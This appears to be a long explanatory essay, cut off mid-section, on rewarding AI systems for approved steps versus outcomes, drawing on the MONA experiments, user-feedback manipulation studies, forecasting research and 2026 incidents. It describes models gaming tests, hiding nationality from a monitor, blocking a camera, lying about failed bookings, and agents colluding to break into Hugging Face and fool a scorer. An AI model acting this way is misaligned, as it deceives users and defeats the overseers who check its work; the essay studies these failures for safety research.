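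One proposal in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post applies debate to each step of a long task. A person sees the work so far and two possible next steps, and AI debaters argue over which is better. The person prefers steps that make sense to them, so they favor several smaller steps over a correct leap they can't follow, even when both reach the same conclusion. Developers train a model to imitate these choices and derive the approval score from that model.

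Shah argued that with this kind of help, a system can exceed unaided humans while remaining below its evaluator. A person with many assistants may be too slow and expensive to run a business from hour to hour, but they can train a single fast system to act as they would advise. That system may use strategies the evaluator never thought of but could have found. However, Christiano noted that if one evaluation takes ten times as much computing as one action by the system, developers will only have enough computing to evaluate fewer than one action in ten.

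The argument also assumes that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Lindner told Filan that he often recognizes an excellent research proposal he would not have come up with himself. The MONA paper says AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with this method. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. He noted that when Lee Sedol came back to the board and saw the move, he thought about it at length instead of dismissing it. Filan added that some AI openings look bad to humans until someone plays them forward about ten moves. He suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement of positions as the approval signal, then measuring how far the program surpasses the amateur.

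Shah conceded that his defence depends on the evaluator being more capable than the system. He thought that people who have to train a system more capable than themselves would probably have to focus on how good the consequences are.

### Actions that work for unknown reasons

Christiano himself raised one of the most serious objections. Suppose an action X reliably has good results, but it is very hard to work out why. An evaluator who approves only what they understand won't approve X. Assistants may eventually explain it, but by then the system will be capable of more sophisticated actions that they can't explain. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano imagines an AI system that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with an argument no physicist can follow. People can build the accelerator and see whether it works, or refuse and give up much of what the AI system could do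 for them.

An evaluator might approve an action because similar actions have worked before. Christiano thought evaluators would need this kind of reasoning to keep up with systems trained on outcomes. However, it relies on past measurements, some of which may be wrong, so it can bring back the risks of outcome rewards even if nobody looks at the result of the current action. Suppose a company tries many ways to protect its network and one of them happens to disable the attack detector. The records will show no attacks, and an evaluator who trusts them will approve the same measure again.

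Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method gives up excellent plans that humans cannot understand, and consider this worthwhile for systems far more capable than humans. They note that such a system could still work faster and at a larger scale than any human, or find a new strategy and explain why it should work. How much the method loses depends on the field. In drug discovery, a compound may work long before anyone knows why, while a business plan that nobody can explain is more likely to be flawed.

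### Fooling the evaluator in one step

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. A chatbot can still flatter a user in one reply, and a programming system can write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Byrnes expects evaluators to reward clear explanations at first, then more elaborate ones, and eventually subtle manipulation or false claims that they can't check.

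MONA's developers argue that these hacks are easier to catch and usually do less damage. A single step offers fewer ways to undermine an evaluation, and it can't lead through increasingly strange situations to one that no human has experienced. Developers also choose how long a step is. Lindner recommended the longest step in which a system could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. That might be an hour of research instead of a day. The right length depends on the system's abilities, and for a very capable system it may be too short to be useful.

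Ngo argued that a plan with many steps can also manipulate an evaluator who only imagines it. In his example, an AI system writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the evaluator has to predict the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. The imagined propaganda persuades the evaluator, who then approves the opening. Ngo added that an evaluator who can't predict the book in enough detail to be influenced also can't reward plans that depend on detail, such as making exactly the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it. This dilemma is less severe if the system shows its reasoning, because an engineer can check a bolt against a drawing without imagining the entire construction.

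Lindner agreed that a manipulative policy might earn the highest possible approval, but he thought training was unlikely to find it. Training changes a system in small steps, and the early steps towards a long manipulation usually look odd to an evaluator and earn no extra approval. Filan pointed out that this argument fails when an evaluator correctly expects a good result but doesn't foresee the bad method the system will use to achieve it. An evaluator who doesn't foresee the result gives no extra approval, and one who foresees both the result and the method will disapprove. For example, an AI system might propose to set up a company that the evaluator rightly expects to be profitable, but the profits might come from fraud. Lindner considered such cases rare when a person thinks a plan through, though he agreed that a prediction market could produce them. Better forecasting can therefore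 make approval less safe if evaluators get better at predicting results before they get better at understanding how those results come about.

### Short-sighted training and long-term goals

Ngo and Shah agreed that a system rewarded one step at a time may still learn to think more than one step ahead. If approval depends on long-term effects, the system gets higher approval by working out those effects for itself.

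Ngo gave a formal version of the point. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the next situation. Define a new reward as

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If the system takes the most approved action at every later step, each approval that the formula subtracts at one step comes back at the next, and the total return equals the approval for the first action. Ordinary training on R therefore has the same best policy as one-step training on M. However, Ngo noted that this holds only if the system can't influence how evaluators compute the scores. Manipulation violates that condition, so the equivalence can't show that the two methods are equally easy to manipulate. It does show that a one-step horizon alone won't prevent long-term planning.

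Byrnes doubts that this kind of supervision would make an advanced system safe. He agrees that it solves one problem, because training never reinforces a power grab that happened to succeed in the real world. But a system that has to think for hours to produce a good proposal will learn to plan, understand its own situation and look for unusual strategies. It will probably also develop preferences about the future, since these help it predict what evaluators will approve. Training strengthens these preferences as long as they favor proposals that evaluators approve. In an unfamiliar situation, the preferences may conflict with what evaluators would approve, and the next proposal could begin an irreversible plan that a low score would come too late to stop.

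Holden Karnofsky was more hopeful about process-based supervision. Byrnes thought the best support for this optimism was the assumption that a system would learn almost entirely by imitating human writing, and so would plan only in ways and for purposes typical of humans. In that case, the safety would come from the imitation. Byrnes was sceptical that imitation alone could produce the most powerful systems. He also expected process-based supervision to take a lot of work, because an evaluator judging one step in a long project may need almost as much context as someone who had done the whole project up to that point.

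Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, MONA, offers no guarantees, and that a system might choose an action that commits its later selves to a goal it already has. Training with MONA would not reward that choice for its later benefits, but it might still, for other reasons, favor systems that make such choices. A path to a harmful result may also happen to look best to people at every step.

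### Advice for current systems

When the MONA paper came out in January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues described the method as "probably unnecessary" for the systems of the time. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and to change the reward whenever they found a hack. This works if developers can notice the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the system, and replace the system before it does serious harm. The researchers expected these conditions to fail as AI systems improved.

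They made an exception for cases where even rare, hidden failures are unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch everything. Suppose a system trained to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner of outgoing code detects it. If the developers penalize the system for setting off the scanner and continue with ordinary reinforcement learning, the system may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. With MONA, an evaluator who sees no purpose in the compression has no reason to approve it. This protection works only if the system compresses the code in one step and sends it in another. If it does both in one step, it is rewarded immediately for avoiding the alarm.

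## Whether rewarding outcomes teaches manipulation

The ransomware case is hypothetical, but Farquhar and colleagues tested smaller versions of the same problem in three experiments. In each, they trained one system with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA.

### Ten copies of an easy test

In the programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model marked the tests for correctness, but those marks counted a tenth as much as the program's score. Losing half the marks for the tests therefore lowered the reward by 0.05, while the reward rose by 0.1 if the program passed one more test. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

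After 300 to 400 training steps, both systems were making fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinarily trained system was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of every word in a text, it tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA-trained system also tested whole sentences. By about step 500, the ordinarily trained system was blatantly hacking. When asked to sort a list of numbers, the MONA-trained system did so, but the ordinarily trained system wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged.

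The tests were so easy that the useless program passed all ten, as a program that really sorted the list would have. The researchers also deducted 0.002 for every character of code, so the useless program, which was shorter, scored 0.016 more.

The researchers ran each method ten times. Ordinary training led to higher measured rewards but produced programs that did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both systems tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

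### Loan summaries that revealed nationality

In the loan task, the system first summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's finances predicted the "correct" decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

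The MONA-trained system scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained system scored higher, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinarily trained system's score fell sharply and the MONA-trained system's barely changed. Ordinary training had taught the system to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor didn't detect.

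In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so the system earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information, which suggests that the penalty did not teach it to do so. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began, and that this reluctance shaped what it tried.

Early in training, the hack also required little coordination between the two steps. The summaries' tone also swayed the decisions of an untrained copy of the model when the researchers gave it the summaries. As training continued, the system learned to write summaries that it could read better than the untrained copy could. The system learned both versions of the hack from the later reward, but only the second clearly required it to coordinate its two steps.

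### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used longer sequences of actions. A system moved around a small grid that held two boxes and a hole. It earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The researchers wanted one box in the hole, but the system could get both in and earn nearly twice as much if it first blocked the camera's view with a box.

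In this setting the researchers varied the optimization horizon from one step to the whole episode of 50. They took the approval scores from a policy that did the task as intended. With a one-step horizon, the system pushed in one box and left the camera alone. At longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons than before. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

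The researchers also added random errors to the approval scores to imitate an evaluator with poor foresight. With larger errors, the one-step system failed more often and needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The researchers could find those horizons because they could see every blocked camera, but a developer who can't recognize the hack would have trouble finding them.

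With no approval at all, the system again needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval. Very poor foresight can therefore be less safe than none. In another test, the researchers started with a system that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. Because this system already used the hack, the test addressed the possibility that a one-step horizon had worked only by making the system less likely to discover it.

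### Hacking returned when approval used results

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the language model's ratings of summaries in the loan task with a different measure of approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, let it make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training still covered only one step, but the system again learned to convey nationality, this time to the frozen model.

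The researchers' rule against basing approval on results therefore matters even when training covers only one step.

### Replacing ideal approval with learned approval

In the camera experiment, approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) tested approval learned from examples. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an episode would end as intended and another to predict whether it would end in hacking, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval score.

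For comparison, Heath took figures from the original team's released data. After ordinary training, the system hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With ideal approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath reanalysed these results but did not repeat the training runs, so his analysis confirms what the original data contain but is not a second experiment.

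Heath's best system with learned approval never hacked either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes and mostly failed at the task. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. As he points out, a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might have made it competent or brought the hacking back. His result doesn't show whether learned approval can prevent hacks and still guide a system well enough to be useful.

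### What a toy setting can show

These experiments are good evidence about cause and effect. In the language-model tasks, the two systems differed only in their optimization horizon, and that difference produced or prevented the hack. The researchers could also measure the true outcome exactly, which is rarely possible for a business plan or a medical programme.

But the researchers designed each task so that a profitable hack was within reach, so we can't infer from the results how often a real task will offer a hack, or whether a system will find it during training. When an episode has only two steps, a system has many chances to stumble on a useful combination of actions. In a plan with hundreds of steps, a system acting at random might never find one, though a capable language model could work one out by reasoning.

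Farquhar and colleagues also report a task where ordinary training did not produce the hack they expected. Two systems bid in a series of auctions, and each was sure to value the item more in half of them. They could have taken turns winning for almost nothing. During training they found several ways to coordinate and earned more when they did, but they went back to bidding against each other, which is also how they behaved under MONA. The researchers suspect that long episodes and training two systems at once made learning unstable. A higher reward for manipulation therefore doesn't guarantee that systems will be manipulating at the end of training.

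### Training on people's reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Within a few rounds, a booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error gave it poor ratings. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

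At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, with background details suggesting that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer checking 50 random conversations would expect to see one with a susceptible user.

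Adding safety examples during training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out problematic conversations helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning in private, they found some signs of deliberate strategy, but far more often the model used it to justify whatever training had rewarded. A system may therefore manipulate people without explicitly planning to.

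In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience by training two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people commented on both and chose one. Training reinforced the version that most of them preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The figures below come from the second method and show the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, and how often another AI model found false or misleading claims in the messages.

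| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The share of election messages with populist rhetoric rose by 2 to 3 percentage points from about a quarter, and the share of social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

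Most of these effects are small in absolute terms. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The 6.3 per cent sales gain reported with it came from the other training method. Success and deception were also only loosely related. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not establish whether deception explained this preference.

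Neither study tested long plans. El and Zou rewarded each message separately, and the conversations in Williams and colleagues' study lasted one or two turns. MONA would have changed little, since a single message was usually enough to deceive someone.

Supporters of outcome rewards could even use these results to argue for waiting longer before giving the reward. The simulated customer chose a product before using it, and the traveller rated the booking assistant before arriving at the airport. Basing the reward on returned products or completed journeys would have exposed many of these lies. But as Ngo accepted, a longer wait also gives a system more opportunity to manipulate the evaluation.

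### Cheating by frontier systems in 2026

More capable systems also try to manipulate their scores. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR wanted to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

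The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. According to R&D World, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR left those attempts out, it got 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A developer who rewarded every task that appeared to succeed would also have rewarded the cheating.

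In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating why, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators' explanation is that the agents wanted to understand how the scoring program worked.

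Breaking into another company looks much more like multi-step reward hacking than a false sales claim does, because the break-in earned the agents no marks by itself and was useful only as preparation for fooling the scorer. The same noze article reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were not genuine, so evaluators can't assume that an agent's own records will show what it did.

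Neither case proves that long-horizon outcome rewards caused the behaviour. The agents might have learned to cheat from short tasks with automatic scoring, or worked out during the test that cheating would raise their score. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model trained in different ways. Still, the incidents are evidence against the idea that this kind of manipulation happens only in toy settings.

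### Penalizing tampering that people discover later

Christiano argues that the obvious response to such cheating, training against it once it is discovered, could make AI systems more dangerous. Suppose the engineer in his earlier example is an AI system, and a company rewards it based on its software's first hour of use. The system learns to hide faults during that hour. Weeks later the company finds out, perhaps because customers have stopped coming back, so it labels the episode as bad and trains the system not to do it again.

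This training might teach the system not to tamper, or only not to tamper in ways that the company will later discover. A system that learns the second lesson has to base its choices on what happens weeks after release, although the company only wanted good software within the hour. If the company investigates for months and penalizes what it finds, it favours systems that plan for months. Eventually, the only failures left would be those that people could no longer correct. Christiano compares this to overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the pattern behind them.

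He illustrates the selection with a group in which 95 per cent of systems have short-term goals and 5 per cent have long-term ones. The short-term systems take every opportunity to tamper, so they get caught, and training favours the rest. In an invented extension of this example, 75 of 100 systems tamper whenever it brings an immediate benefit, 20 are honest, and 5 are patient, tampering only when nobody will ever find out. If each round of investigation removes 90 per cent of the first group, fewer than one of the 75 is left after two rounds. The share of patient tamperers rises from 5 to 19 per cent, but there are still four honest systems for each of them, because the penalties affect neither group. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether training is more likely to produce honest systems or patient tamperers in the first place.

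One critic objected that the problem would become serious only if companies ignored it. Even a very capable system would find it hard to hide tampering almost perfectly, so some of the damage would be discovered. The critic compared a company using such a system to one that employs a dishonest worker or keeps careless accounts. Such a company suffers much of the harm itself, so it has good reason to act.

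Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits. He doubted that this would make companies remove the cause, because they can quickly train away any problem common enough to affect their income. He thought companies might well adopt an easy technical solution if there was one. Otherwise he expected competition to push them towards penalizing whatever they catch, since a company that refuses to do this may lose business to one that does it. Another participant thought most of the harm would fall on society instead, as with climate change, and that companies would mistake a drop in visible failures for a solution.

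A second objection was that companies would divide the work among AI systems, so no single system would need to optimize the company's profits ten years ahead. One system could write code and another could look for bugs, each with a simple goal such as making a website respond faster. Christiano thought this likely and was fairly optimistic about it. But he compared the people in charge to non-experts supervising senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. Even if the engineers argued about each other's work, the supervisors might be unable to tell who was right. If the company penalized mistakes it discovered later, the systems would again have a longer-term incentive.

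The critics also suggested that developers could stop training a system after deploying it. Christiano replied that if the system kept behaving as it had in training, it would still choose actions that would have earned a high reward there. If it behaved differently, it would probably perform worse, and its developers would want to retrain it. He also argued that a system trained on short tasks could still develop long-term goals. Language models learn a good deal about how events unfold over years just by predicting the next word, and he expected that a little further training could lead them to use this knowledge to pursue long-term goals.

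Christiano put the chance that tampering becomes a significant problem at 40 per cent if developers keep using roughly the same techniques, though he called this a wild guess. The experiments only partially support his argument. Williams and colleagues sometimes got subtler manipulation after filtering out the obvious kind, which fits the first stage of his argument. But in the loan task, the system hid nationality even when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for being open. Neither experiment tested whether penalizing a system for tampering discovered later gives it longer-term goals.

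### Experiments that could settle the question

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of incidents like the one at Hugging Face to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Developers change many things between model versions, which makes it difficult to trace an incident back to a particular training run, so controlled training runs would give a clearer answer.

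Researchers could train several copies of the same model on the same realistic tasks, such as managing a software project or a simulated business for several months. They would reward every copy based on the same measured results but vary the optimization horizon from a single step to the entire project. Independent investigators would then determine the true outcomes of a sample of projects and keep their findings out of training. If long-horizon rewards teach manipulation, the gap between measured and true outcomes should grow with the horizon.

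Researchers would also have to compare the runs at similar levels of skill, because a longer horizon usually produces a more capable system, which may manipulate more for that reason alone. They would need to test several intermediate horizons as well, since the effect may not increase steadily. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which a system with a one-step horizon earns 91 points and one with a two-step horizon earns −91, because the path that looks best over two steps ends badly.

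Testing Christiano's argument would take a second round of training. Researchers would penalize some of the systems for any tampering discovered within a month, leave the others unpenalized, and then give all of them new opportunities to tamper. Tampering would be discoverable within a day in some cases, within a year in others, and never in the rest. Systems that had learned honesty from the penalties would pass up every opportunity, while systems that had learned to avoid detection would still tamper where they expected nobody to find it.

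## How well evaluators foresee distant effects

If developers reward plans by their predicted consequences instead of their observed outcomes to avoid teaching manipulation, evaluators will sometimes pick the wrong plan. The harm from these mistakes depends on how accurate the predictions are. Researchers have measured this accuracy in several fields, but rarely over many years.

### Choosing the best of 16 plans

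Suppose an AI system proposes 16 plans whose true outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator with perfect foresight would pick the best one, which on average is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A real evaluator picks the plan with the highest prediction. Let ρ be the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. If the predictions also follow a bell curve, a plan that looks x standard deviations better than average turns out, on average, to be ρx better. So

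expected gain = ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a bell curve. With 16 plans and a correlation of 0.3, the gain is 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53.

If an evaluator's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with actual outcomes, it loses 70 per cent of the possible gain. Comparing more plans recovers little of that loss because m(n), the expected value of the best of n plans, grows slowly with n. The evaluator would need to choose from about 300 million plans to do as well as one with perfect foresight could with 16.

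Speed makes up for some of this. Evaluators can make four choices in a week, and four gains of 0.53 add up to more than one gain of 1.77 that takes a year. But the gains add up this way only if each choice builds on the last and the errors are independent. Evaluators who overrate redesigns in one choice will probably overrate them in later ones.

The formula also assumes that predictions are as reliable for the most attractive plans as for ordinary ones. Training makes this less likely because it favours anything that raises the prediction, including features that exploit an evaluator's mistakes. The last column of the table covers the case where one plan in 100 has a hidden flaw that makes it look better than every sound plan, although its true outcome is 2 standard deviations below average.

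| Plans compared | Gain with perfect foresight | Gain with correlation 0.3 | Same, with 1 flawed plan in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | −0.99 |

A flawed plan appears in 4 per cent of lists of four but in 63 per cent of lists of 100, so a longer search leads to a worse choice. Reinforcement learning typically tries far more than 100 plans. Testing the evaluator on a few dozen ordinary plans might not reveal the problem.

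### Forecasts over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other forecasters how likely certain countries were to openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last 25-year period ended in 2022. The researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

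The study used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Specialists averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons, and the others averaged 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, too small a difference to be meaningful. Errors grew with time 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

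Even the 25-year nuclear forecasts distinguished well between countries that acquired the weapons and countries that didn't. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, gives the specialists a score of 0.97 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance. If we pick one country from each group, there is about a 97 per cent chance that the specialists considered the one that acquired the weapons more likely to do so. The follow-up attributes results like this partly to easy questions and partly to unusually good forecasters.

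The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The results are evidence against the view that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead, but evaluators of AI plans can't limit themselves to subjects that change slowly.

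Tetlock and colleagues also discuss a common error in judging risks that build up over time. A 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war, if each year is independent, becomes a 63 per cent chance over a century. Some people average the yearly figures and conclude that the chance over the century is also 1 per cent. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a plan that has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly each month, where the chance over five years is 45 per cent.

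### Predicting what an action will change

To judge a plan, an evaluator must predict the difference it would make. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal on Manifund, calls such predictions "impact" forecasts. It distinguishes them from "state" forecasts, which predict the state of the world, such as whether a country will acquire nuclear weapons, and notes that most research concerns state forecasts. Randomized experiments can test impact forecasts because they compare people who received a treatment with similar people who didn't.

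*Predicting Experimental Results* reports some of the most encouraging evidence on forecasting. In the study, 208 academic experts predicted how 15 treatments, such as different payments and messages, would affect people's effort on an online task. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, a higher rank or relevant experience were no more accurate than the others. If forecasts of plans' outcomes had the same correlation, choosing the plan with the best forecast out of 16 would give an outcome 1.36 standard deviations better, on average, than choosing at random.

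Individual experts do worse when they choose between policies. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large experiments on subjects such as employment, psychotherapy and vaccination. Only 65 per cent of individual experts could tell which of two policies had worked better, when guessing would get 50 per cent. For bell curves, a correlation ρ corresponds to picking the better of two plans with probability

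½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

By this formula, 65 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which would give a gain of 0.80 with 16 plans. The worked example's correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 60 per cent. Chance variation in the experiments' results probably makes the experts look somewhat worse than they were.

These studies bear on Shah and Ngo's disagreement about whether evaluators make scattered errors or share a mistaken belief. Averaging removes scattered errors, so the large advantage of the average forecast suggests that they are common. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors, however. *Forecasting Social Science*, which analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, found that forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average, although their average forecast is still quite predictive. Shared overestimation does harm when it is greater for one kind of plan than another, because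 it can then change how the plans are ranked, and asking more people won't correct it. Overestimating every plan equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

Technology companies routinely test changes to their products by showing them to a random share of users. In *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009), Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported that only about a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, though people who knew the product well had thought each one worth building. Approval from knowledgeable people is therefore weak evidence that a particular change will help, even when the result is only weeks away. Their judgement may still have been useful, since the ideas they rejected may have been worse.

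Evidence about effects that arrive years later is much scarcer. The researcher on Manifund collected predictions about seven experiments that had followed people for at least five years. In a later progress report, the researcher wrote that experienced forecasters predicted both short-run and long-run effects better than academics, who did better than lay people. Forecasting skill therefore seems to carry over to predicting impact, but the ranking doesn't show how accurate any group was.

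### AI forecasters in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions are about data such as economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, built by Cassi AI, was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

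Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raised a problem that matters more for judging plans. An entrant in ForecastBench could do well on market questions by copying the current market price, which the benchmark provides, but an evaluator looking at a new plan usually has no price to copy. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the market price, and after correction for the number of tests, none beat it.

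In spring 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus held a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions. On a scale where 0 means equal performance, the AI team scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't establish which team was better. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

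On 5 September, an AI system won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the cup covers only four months and that its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. It also cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

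Good forecasters can also make the same mistake as one another. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the same error among top human and AI forecasters, year after year. Some experts think this is a single failure that affects many related questions. Others suspect that starting from historical averages, which usually works well, fails when a field changes this fast. Either way, if evaluators expect AI to become able to translate legal documents later than it actually does, they will overrate every plan that involves hiring translators for the next five years.

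### From events to the effects of a plan

An evaluator can be good at predicting events and still judge plans poorly. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, meaning questions about what will happen if something else happens first. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, companies that send billing reminders may keep more customers only because well-run companies are more likely to send them.

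Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had AI systems predict the effects of experiments from the plans that economists had published before running them. The systems had no web access, and Vivalt used only results released after each system's training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. On the 538 questions where the experiments' sampling noise could be corrected for, the corrected errors were 0.0145 and 0.0323. If the second figure is roughly the variance of the true effects, this implies a correlation of about 0.74 between the predicted and true effects.

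That is much better than the 0.3 in the worked example, but the task was easier in some ways. Part of the skill is telling different types of experiment apart, whereas an evaluator usually compares plans with the same goal. A few papers with unusual results account for much of the error, and the best and worst plans are likely to be unusual too. Also, economists wrote these plans to learn something, not to get a high score from an AI forecaster. The correlation could be much lower for plans shaped by training to get high predictions.

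Vivalt also found that the systems' estimates of their own uncertainty were usually reliable. Their 80 per cent ranges contained the result about 80 per cent of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Evaluators could therefore give less weight to attractive predictions with wide ranges. This would fail if training produced plans that led the forecaster to give narrow ranges around wrong predictions.

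### Training forecasters on what happened

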